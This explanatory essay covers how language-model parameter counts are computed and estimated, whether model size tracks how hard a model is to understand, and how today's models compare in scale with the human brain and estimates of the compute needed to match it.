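# Model size from today's language models to a hypothetical superintelligence, and whether parameter counts measure how hard a system is to understand

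## What is a parameter, and what would it mean to understand a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its predictions depend on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers choose the form of the calculation, give the parameters random starting values, and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the predictions improve. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), a doctoral thesis on how networks represent information, shows how much this number has grown. A 1989 network that recognised digits had 9,760 parameters, a 1990 network that learned how words in a sentence depend on each other had 50, and recent language models have more than 400 billion. The range from smallest to largest is nearly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

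People who write about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, often extend this series of parameter counts and suppose that each tenfold increase puts the system further beyond human understanding. We need to know what a parameter does and what counts as understanding to judge whether they are right.

### What the numbers do

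The simplest model with parameters is a weighted sum. A lender might take an applicant's income, the age of her accounts and her number of late payments, multiply each by a fixed number, and add the results to get a score. The three multipliers are the parameters. A neural network is built in layers. Each layer computes many such sums side by side, applies a simple rule to the results (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes them to the next layer.

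Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of training text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257 distinct tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, a row of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts.

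The first part, made up of attention heads, moves information between positions in the text. A head derives three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It measures how similar one token's query is to each of the keys, and uses the similarities as weights in a sum over the values (*When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?*, 2020). In "Anna filled the kettle because she wanted tea", if the query for "she" is very similar to the key for "Anna", the head brings information about Anna to the position of "she". The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its width (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies the simple rule, and shrinks the vector back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

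Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The procedure then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way, without regard to whether a person could read the resulting numbers. A standard training run by Kaplan and colleagues repeated these steps 250,000 times, each time on 512 stretches of 1,024 tokens.

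### Counting GPT-3

The parameters of a transformer sit in rectangular tables, so anyone who knows the dimensions can count them. Write *d* for the width. The attention part of a layer has one table of *d* × *d* numbers each for queries, keys and values, and a fourth that recombines the output of the heads, which makes 4*d*². The feed-forward part has one table of *d* × 4*d* to stretch the vector and another of 4*d* × *d* to shrink it, which makes 8*d*². With *L* layers,

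parameters ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*².

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, lists 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 12,288², or about 1.81 billion parameters per layer, and 173.9 billion across all 96 layers. It leaves out the token table, which adds 50,257 × 12,288, or about 0.6 billion, and a much smaller table for positions. Including both brings the total to 174.6 billion, compared with the published figure of 175 billion.

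Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, and doubling the width quadruples it. Two thirds of GPT-3's parameters are in the feed-forward networks and one third in the attention heads. The blog post *How does GPT 3 spend its 175B parameters* does the same calculation for all eight sizes of GPT-3 and comes within about 1% of the published figure for seven of them. The post's author suspects the eighth differs because of a misprint in OpenAI's table.

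The formula greatly undercounts the parameters of small networks because it omits the token table, which makes up most of the model at that size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a network with three layers and a width of 96 that has 5.17 million parameters. The formula gives 0.33 million, which is 93.5% too low. For the largest network on the list, with 902 million parameters, the formula's result is 8.4% too low. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token table because the relation between size and loss was cleaner without it. The choice of counting convention can therefore considerably change a comparison between an early model and a recent one, but the effect is far too small to matter across ten orders of magnitude.

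The parameter count also doesn't determine a network's shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers and width 1,600. By the formula, these have 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The deeper network passes each token through eight times as many successive steps, which ought to make some difference to someone tracing what happens inside.

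### Total parameters, active parameters and file size

In GPT-3, every token passes through every layer's full set of tables. Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their layers have many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, 114.7 billion of them in the experts. The router picks 4 of 128 experts, so each token uses one thirty-second of the expert parameters, or about 3.6 billion. Attention adds 0.96 billion and the final conversion into probabilities about 0.58 billion, for a total of 5.1 billion active parameters.

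A model's size can mean its total or its active parameter count, and the two give different comparisons. The larger gpt-oss model is 5.6 times as big as the smaller one (20.9 billion) by total count, but 1.4 times as big (3.6 billion) by active count. For this reason, *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, warns against taking the "120b" in the name to mean 120 billion parameters' worth of computation. The gap between the counts can be wider still. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) published with its weights, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. But different tokens go to different experts, so over a page of text such a model may use far more of its parameters than the active count suggests. A researcher has to deal with 5.1 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b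 to account for one token, but all 116.8 billion to account for the model.

The parameter count also doesn't determine how much information the parameters hold, because each one can be stored with more or fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but would take up about 88 at 4 bits. OpenAI stored the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b at an average of 4.25 bits, and the model's file is about 65 gigabytes. The same number of parameters would take up about 234 gigabytes if all of them were stored at 16 bits.

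### Three things people mean by understanding

"We don't understand these models" can mean that nobody can explain the parts, that nobody can follow the reasoning, or that nobody can predict the behaviour. It is possible to do one of these without the others. A man at a restaurant he and his wife know well can predict that she will order the fish, and he is nearly always right, though he can't explain a single neuron in her brain. If she orders lamb one evening and mentions that she had fish for lunch, he follows her reasoning at once, even though he didn't predict the order. An engineer can explain every part of a lottery machine, but nobody can predict the draw.

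The reason she gives may also be wrong about how she decided. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on how loosely researchers were using the word "interpretable", Lipton (2016) notes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. An explanation after the fact can still be useful, but it is different from knowing how the decision was made. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first.

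His own strictest definition is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes models before the rise of machine learning as simulatable, because a person can hold a short set of rules or a small decision tree in mind. The lender's three-term score is simulatable too. But Lipton denies that linear models, which are weighted sums like that score, are inherently interpretable, since with enough terms they stop being simulatable. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had raised the case of a linear model with a million inputs, where the evidence for a prediction is spread over all of them. A person who did one addition or multiplication per second, day and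 night, would need 23 days to compute a single score, and would still have no better idea of why it was high or low.

By the same arithmetic, language models stopped meeting this standard long ago. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For GPT-3 that is 350 billion operations, or some 11,000 years of work by hand for one token. With its 5.1 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b would take a little over 300 years. Lipton anticipated this difference when he suggested that simulatability might come in two kinds, one that depends on a model's total size and one that depends on the computation needed for a single output. His example was the decision tree. A balanced tree with a million end points takes only twenty yes-or-no questions to get through.

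How much time is "reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition leave only several orders of magnitude to argue over. If so, models become too large to simulate by hand early in their growth, and adding parameters after that makes no difference to simulatability. A model with a billion parameters is already past that point, so one with a trillion is no less simulatable.

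A large model can still be explainable part by part. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The million-term sum may qualify, since every weight attaches to one named input. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study of simple models, still sorts them by Lipton's categories ten years later and counts linear models as decomposable for that reason. Lipton is more cautious. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a weight that looks self-explanatory may mean little when read alone. And to match a neural network's performance, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have processed so heavily that nobody can describe them plainly.

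### How researchers take a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field don't expect to explain a transformer weight by weight, so they look for larger units. Four of their terms come up often.

A **feature** is a direction or pattern in a network's internal activity that represents something, such as a place or a grammatical role. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, this activity changes with every text. In GPT-3, it is a vector of 12,288 numbers for each token at each layer.

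A **circuit** is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. An early attention head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. An early article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on this research, reverse-engineered several toy models that had attention heads but no feed-forward networks. It said that fully reverse-engineering realistic models was still "a very long way" off. *How does GPT 3 spend its 175B parameters* notes that leaving out the feed-forward networks omits two thirds of GPT-3's parameters.

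In **superposition**, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. On a flat sheet, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must partly overlap with at least one of them. Overlap causes interference between features, but only a little if few of them are active at any moment. Because a single number in the vector may belong to many features at once, a researcher can't interpret the vector by reading its numbers one by one.

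A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that researchers train to undo this. It converts the vector into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then rebuilds the original vector from the list. Ideally, each entry is one feature. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts on which it is active, and they then have to test whether the label is right.

### More parameters, less understanding?

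Conklin writes that the difficulty of understanding these networks comes "in no small part" from their scale. As models grow, they represent information in vectors with more dimensions, and people have poor intuitions about such spaces. This is a natural argument, and looser versions of it are very common. Its first step is that more parameters make a model more complex, and its second is that this complexity makes the model harder to understand.

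The inference to test is that more parameters mean more complexity, and that more complexity means less understanding. The first step is true by definition unless complexity means something other than parameter count. Here it means conceptual complexity, the length and difficulty of the shortest explanation that lets a person account for what a system does. A sum with a million weights, all equal to 2, has a million parameters, but "add everything up and double it" explains it completely. Trained networks are far less tidy, and how much shorter their explanations can be than their lists of weights is an empirical question. The second step needs to specify which kind of understanding is supposed to decrease. The husband at the restaurant is good at predicting a system of enormous complexity, while a researcher who had labelled every feature in a network might still be bad at predicting what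 it does.

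## How large are today's models, and how well is that known?

OpenAI published the sizes of its early language models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI gave no size for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The figure usually cited is 1.8 trillion, about ten times GPT-3's size, but OpenAI has never confirmed it.

Erdil (2024) took the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 as given in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Model sizes had grown tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, they would have reached nearly 8 trillion parameters 21 months later, in December 2024. But they fell, and Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, had about 200 billion parameters and that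 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model from its rival Anthropic, had about 400 billion.

Both of those are estimates, but the open-weight models of the time, whose parameters anyone can download and count, support the same conclusion. Erdil named Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, as the best of them, and both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, Llama 3.3 outperformed it with about one twenty-sixth as many.

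Erdil's explanation is largely about cost. The computation needed to train a model scales roughly with its active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on, so a developer can use the same budget to train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured large models, but the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 favoured smaller ones trained on more text. Then ChatGPT brought in far more users than developers had planned for. A developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money for every token it generates, so with enough users it makes sense to train an even smaller model on even more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. Meta released both Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a 70-billion-parameter size, but used more computation to train Llama 3.

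Developers also learned to get more out of small models. In distillation, they train a small model to match the output of a large one, and Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. Some models had begun to write out long reasoning before they answered. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, a low cost per token matters much more. Developers had also started using other models to generate training text, which takes computation but doesn't make the new model larger.

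Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

### Published sizes since then

Open-weight models have grown again. The largest that Erdil mentioned was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is about four times as large. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, lists 1 trillion each for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, 744 billion for Z.ai's GLM-5, and 675 billion for a recent version of Mistral Large. All of these models are still smaller than GPT-4 is reported to be.

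They are also all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Total parameter counts have grown since GPT-3 in 2020, but the active counts of these models have fallen. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token, as GPT-3 did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as many for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, about a tenth as many as GPT-3 used for each token.

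### Estimating size from speed and price

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models without releasing the parameters, and they almost never say how many there are. Nikolić suggests a commercial motive, since the number would let outsiders work out what a model costs to run. Erdil works in the other direction, estimating the parameter counts of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from what they cost to run.

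To generate a token, a chip has to read the active parameters from its memory and calculate with them, so a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, which ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user. GPT-4 Turbo, released between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, cost $30 and ran at up to 55 tokens per second. The original GPT-4 cost $60. The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's lower price and higher speed is that it was much smaller.

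To estimate the size, Erdil assumed that an H200, an Nvidia chip for running such models, costs $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, the chip must generate 300,000 tokens an hour to cover its cost, or 83 per second across all users. For OpenAI to keep half the price as profit, it must generate 167 per second. Serving more users at once raises the total but slows the output each user gets. An internal Epoch AI model calculates this trade-off for GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. Erdil estimated that OpenAI could comfortably deliver more than 100 tokens per second to each user at its actual price if the model were about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

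The estimate's weak point is Anthropic's profit margin, which outsiders don't know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 60 tokens per second at $15 per million. Erdil thought a very well-optimised setup might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even. He estimated 400 billion parameters by assuming Anthropic makes a healthy profit, and by noting that the model hardly slowed down on very long inputs. If Anthropic had been selling at cost, the same evidence would fit a model several times larger.

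The method also assumes that GPT-4o is a smaller copy of GPT-4, with the same share of active parameters. A model that activates a smaller share can have more parameters in total and run just as fast. The assumption matters more now than in 2024, when the best open-weight models were still dense.

### Estimating size from famous texts

Another approach estimates a model's size from what it has memorised, rather than from prices. A network has to store whatever it memorises in its parameters, so a larger one can memorise more. Nikolić tests this with 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost any large collection of training text will contain many times. He gives a model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. For each text, he tests 100 random places at each of six fragment lengths, using five wordings of the request, and counts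 an answer as right if any wording produces the correct word. With four obscure texts added for comparison, this takes 123,000 queries per model.

The result for each model is a list of 444 accuracy figures. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of these figures that best separates the models from one another, and this gives every model a single score, *z*. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

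parameters in billions ≈ 41.18 × *e*^(0.62*z*).

Each additional point of *z* multiplies the size by about 1.9. When he left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of 2. He therefore halves the estimate for an unknown model and treats the result as a lower bound. He also compares the unknown model with each dense model, text by text. If the unknown model does significantly better than one with 405 billion parameters, he concludes that it has at least 405 billion too. His final bound is the higher of the two.

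The lower bounds are valid for models whose size we know, but they are loose. For 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound was 111 billion. WizardLM-2 8x22B has 176 billion parameters, but its estimate before halving was 302 billion, so its bound was valid only because of the halving. In theory, even the unhalved estimate should never be too high, because a mixture-of-experts model can't memorize more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

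Among closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest bound, 433 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 got 111 billion, the same as GPT-4o and about half the bound for its predecessor, GPT-5.3. If these bounds were between 11% and 86% of the true sizes, Opus 4.6 would have between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.4 between 0.13 and 1 trillion. However, Nikolić found no reliable way to convert a bound into a size. The method will also underestimate the size of any model trained not to recite books.

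### Estimating size from obscure facts

Famous books are only a small part of what a large model stores. A different test, also from 2026, uses obscure facts. A model can't deduce that the town of Eliot in Maine dates from 1810, as it might deduce the answer to a mathematical problem it has never seen. It must have stored the date, and its parameters have room for only a limited number of such facts.

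The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the third includes one about the year of the Battle of Hastings, and the seventh includes one about which country has a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). A question's tier depends on which of six increasingly strong models answer it correctly. For example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't, it goes into the fourth tier. Questions that none of the six models answer correctly go into the seventh.

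The next step was to give the test to 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of their size, which accounts for 91% of the variation between them:

score in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

To estimate a closed model's size, one runs this backwards from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, which is 58.4 points above 24.2. Dividing 58.4 by 15.9 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 80.5%, which gives 3.5 trillion. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5 and from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion for Claude Fable 5.

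The bands are this wide because the score changes slowly with size. A tenfold larger model gains 15.9 points, so an error of 10 points changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(10/15.9), or about 4.3. The factor of 3.2 corresponds to an error of only 8 points. Ambiguous questions, a different way of marking wrong answers, or a model's low rate of guessing could easily cause an error that large.

The line is accurate for some models of known size. It gives 106 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion. But it gives 1.5 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion and was one of the 93 models used to fit the line. If GPT-5.5 holds as much knowledge for its size as DeepSeek-V4-Flash does, it has about 0.9 trillion parameters rather than the 4.7 trillion the line gives. The only models above 1 trillion parameters used in the fit are DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's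 Kimi models, which are just over that size, so the estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are extrapolations.

### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The first version of this test put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on Twitter. That version deducted a point for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know", so a model that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score on a hard tier. According to the written description, these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero.

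Replacing negative scores with zero helped small models most, because they guess more on questions they can't answer. This made the line through all the models flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a bigger lead in size, so the estimates for the strongest models rose sharply.

Two researchers who reran the analysis found the discrepancy. They also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size, because they argued that a method whose estimate can fall more than sixfold after two corrections isn't reliable enough to give one.

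The test's author agreed that it couldn't yet estimate the size of closed models reliably. He replied with a list of its estimates under different combinations of settings, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. He also said that AI agents had produced the code, the data and the paper in about four days, with no outside review.

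The current estimate of 4.7 trillion comes from his revised version, which has no penalty for wrong answers. Scores can no longer go below zero, so the old discrepancy disappears. Removing the penalty is a sensible simplification, but it doesn't show that the new estimate is right. The fit to the open-weight models is almost equally good with no penalty, a small one or a large one, but the choice changes the estimates for closed models considerably. Going from no penalty to the heaviest one in the revised paper raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion, because Claude tends to answer "I don't know" while GPT-4.1 tends to guess.

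Refusals cause the most obvious errors. With no penalty, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declines 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The line gives 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. Anthropic is very unlikely to have replaced its model with one less than a twentieth of the size, and Nikolić's method, which doesn't depend on whether a model is willing to answer trivia questions, gives a lower bound of 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.

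The table compares that method with the revised facts test for six closed models. The right-hand column applies the formula above to each model's score with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Estimate from obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 390 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |
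| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |

In four of the six rows, the estimate is above the bound, so the two are compatible. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate is below the bound, but by less than the factor of 3.2 that the facts test allows for. The two contradict each other only for Claude Sonnet 4. The estimate for GPT-4o is the best supported, because Erdil's figure of 200 billion, which he got from speed and price, is also above the bound and is within a factor of 2 of the facts estimate. A few hundred billion parameters is a reasonable guess for GPT-4o. There is much less evidence for GPT-5.5, and I wouldn't trust any figure more precise than "probably trillions".

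Even so, this roughly tenfold uncertainty is small compared with the early growth in model size. GPT-3 was 1,500 times the size of GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. If GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, it is 9 to 86 times the size of GPT-3, after about six years.

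## How many orders of magnitude lie between today's models, a brain and a superintelligence?

Comparisons between language models and brains usually compare the number of parameters with the number of synapses, the junctions that pass signals between nerve cells. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that most estimates for the human brain lie between 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) and 10¹⁵ synapses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the brain has about 60 to 600 times as many synapses as that model has parameters. For GPT-5.5, whose size outsiders can only estimate, the ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 670. Both gaps are roughly one to three orders of magnitude, which is less than the growth from GPT-1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

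However, the gap depends on what we count in a brain, such as synapses or bits of memory. Measured in bits, a brain could be far larger than GPT-3 or smaller than GPT-1.

### A brain in bits

The amount of data a synapse can store depends on how many different strengths it can have. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, who found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, enough for 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates he collected run from 0.25 to 5 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold about 59 terabytes, or 170 times as much as GPT-3's parameters take up at 16 bits. At 0.25 bits each, they hold about 3 terabytes, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters would take up at 16 bits.

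These figures describe capacity, not how much is actually stored. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on how much people retain of what they read and see to estimate that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Zheng and Meister (2024) found in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people type, talk and play games at about 10 bits per second. Someone who learned at that rate day and night for 80 years and forgot nothing would store about 3 gigabytes.

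The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that sensory input is extremely repetitive, as it is for someone who sits in a room and stares at a screen. People therefore may not learn far more than 10 bits per second, even though their eyes and ears deliver far more. Attempts to measure the information in an image usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Branwen adds that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence despite missing a large part of the sensory stream.

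Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, allows for more learned information than Landauer did. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he says he thinks a person has learned at most about 100 billion incompressible bits. That is only one bit for every thousand synapses, which surprised him at first.

The instructions for growing a brain are also short. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome fits into 6.2 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Even if the genome only described synapses, it would have one bit for every 16,000 of them, so it can encode general rules for wiring a brain but not the strength of each synapse.

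The last column of the table shows how many 16-bit parameters would take up the same space.

| What is counted | Bits | Storage | Same space in 16-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 59 terabytes | 29 trillion |
| Most a person has learned, according to Byrnes | 10¹¹ | 12.5 gigabytes | 6.3 billion |
| 80 years at 10 bits per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 gigabytes | 1.6 billion |
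| Human genome | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 0.8 gigabytes | 390 million |
| Retained memory, according to Landauer | 10⁹ | 0.125 gigabytes | 63 million |

The figure in the first row is nearly half a million times the one in the last. Landauer's method counts what people can recall or recognise in a test, so it leaves out much of what they know how to do, such as judging the distance of an approaching car. By his figure, GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, already had more storage than a person's memory needs, yet it could do almost nothing that its developers could. The synapse figure is more useful for estimating how much hardware a copy of a brain would need, and the lower figures are more useful for estimating how much a person has learned.

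### Why a synapse isn't a parameter

In the simplest model, a synapse resembles a parameter. When an electrical pulse from a nerve cell, called a spike, reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount set by the synapse's strength. Carlsmith lists several things this model omits. Release of the chemical signal is partly random, with a probability at a single release site that can be below 10% or above 90%. The effect on the receiving cell also rises and fades over time, and one engineer's estimate allows 40 arithmetic operations per spike for that alone. Each synapse also contains molecular machinery that nobody fully understands, some of which changes the synapse's strength as the animal learns. If all this matters to what a brain can do, it would take several parameters to describe one synapse.

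Other differences make a synapse count for less than a parameter. Its strength may take only a few bits to describe, and it is idle most of the time. GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token, but an average synapse receives a spike only 0.1 to 1 times per second. Carlsmith bases this rate mainly on the brain's energy use. In one calculation he cites, neurons firing 1.8 times per second on average would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. So perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's synapses carry a spike in a given tenth of a second, which makes the brain more like a mixture-of-experts model than like GPT-3 in this respect.

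Parts of the brain also do work that a computer may not need. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which Byrnes thinks is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals.

Gwern uses GPT-3 to show how odd it is to compare parameters with synapses. He puts the brain very loosely at 100 trillion parameters, and notes that many people take the neuroscience to imply that each is worth thousands of artificial ones. GPT-3 would then have less than one part in 100,000 of what a brain has. He doubts that the fraction is so small, and asks what a brain could contain that would take another 99,999 networks of that size to hold. If the fraction is closer to one part in 1,000, the brain uses its synapses very wastefully.

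Some biological evidence suggests that the human brain is larger than its abilities require. People can do well after losing a large part of the brain, as long as it happens early in childhood. Chimpanzees have less than a third of a human's brain, but Gwern thinks they often seem a match for some humans in ingenuity. Ravens and parrots do impressive things with much smaller brains still. Byrnes thinks an artificial network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. The network isn't necessarily more capable overall, since chess is a narrow skill and a bee has to fly, find flowers and get home, but the comparison shows that you can't rank the two by counting connections.

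Synapse counts are an even worse guide to how hard a nervous system is to understand. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The 1989 network that recognised digits had more parameters than that. Researchers have had a map of the worm's neurons and connections since 1986, yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behaviour. Carlsmith also describes an experiment by Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

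### From brains to model sizes

Carlsmith wanted to know how much computation would be enough to match a brain, given the right software. He measured it in floating-point operations per second, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a decimal point. His main method is a short multiplication:

- There are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second.
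- Each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to model, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the human brain, and put the probability that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10%. He compared this result with estimates scaled up from the retina and the visual cortex, and with a limit calculated by dividing the brain's energy supply by the minimum energy that physics allows per operation. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the answer.

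The computation needed to simulate a brain depends much on the level of detail. Carlsmith cites a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom that put it at 10¹⁵ operations per second if the simulation treats neurons as populations, and at 10⁴³ if it includes the random behaviour of single molecules. His own range assumes that a cell's inner workings matter only when they affect the signals it sends to other cells. He compares the task to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the smallest number that would do.

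Operations per second aren't parameters, so forecasters need another step. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of two operations per parameter per token gives a rough conversion:

parameters ≈ operations per second ÷ (2 × tokens per second).

A network that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would have 5 × 10¹³ parameters if it processed ten tokens per second, and 5 × 10¹² if it processed a hundred. A brain has no token rate, so we can't choose between these rates on biological grounds. At ten tokens per second, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second corresponds to 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ parameters. These figures count only active parameters, the ones used to process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion per token, about a thousandth of 5 × 10¹³.

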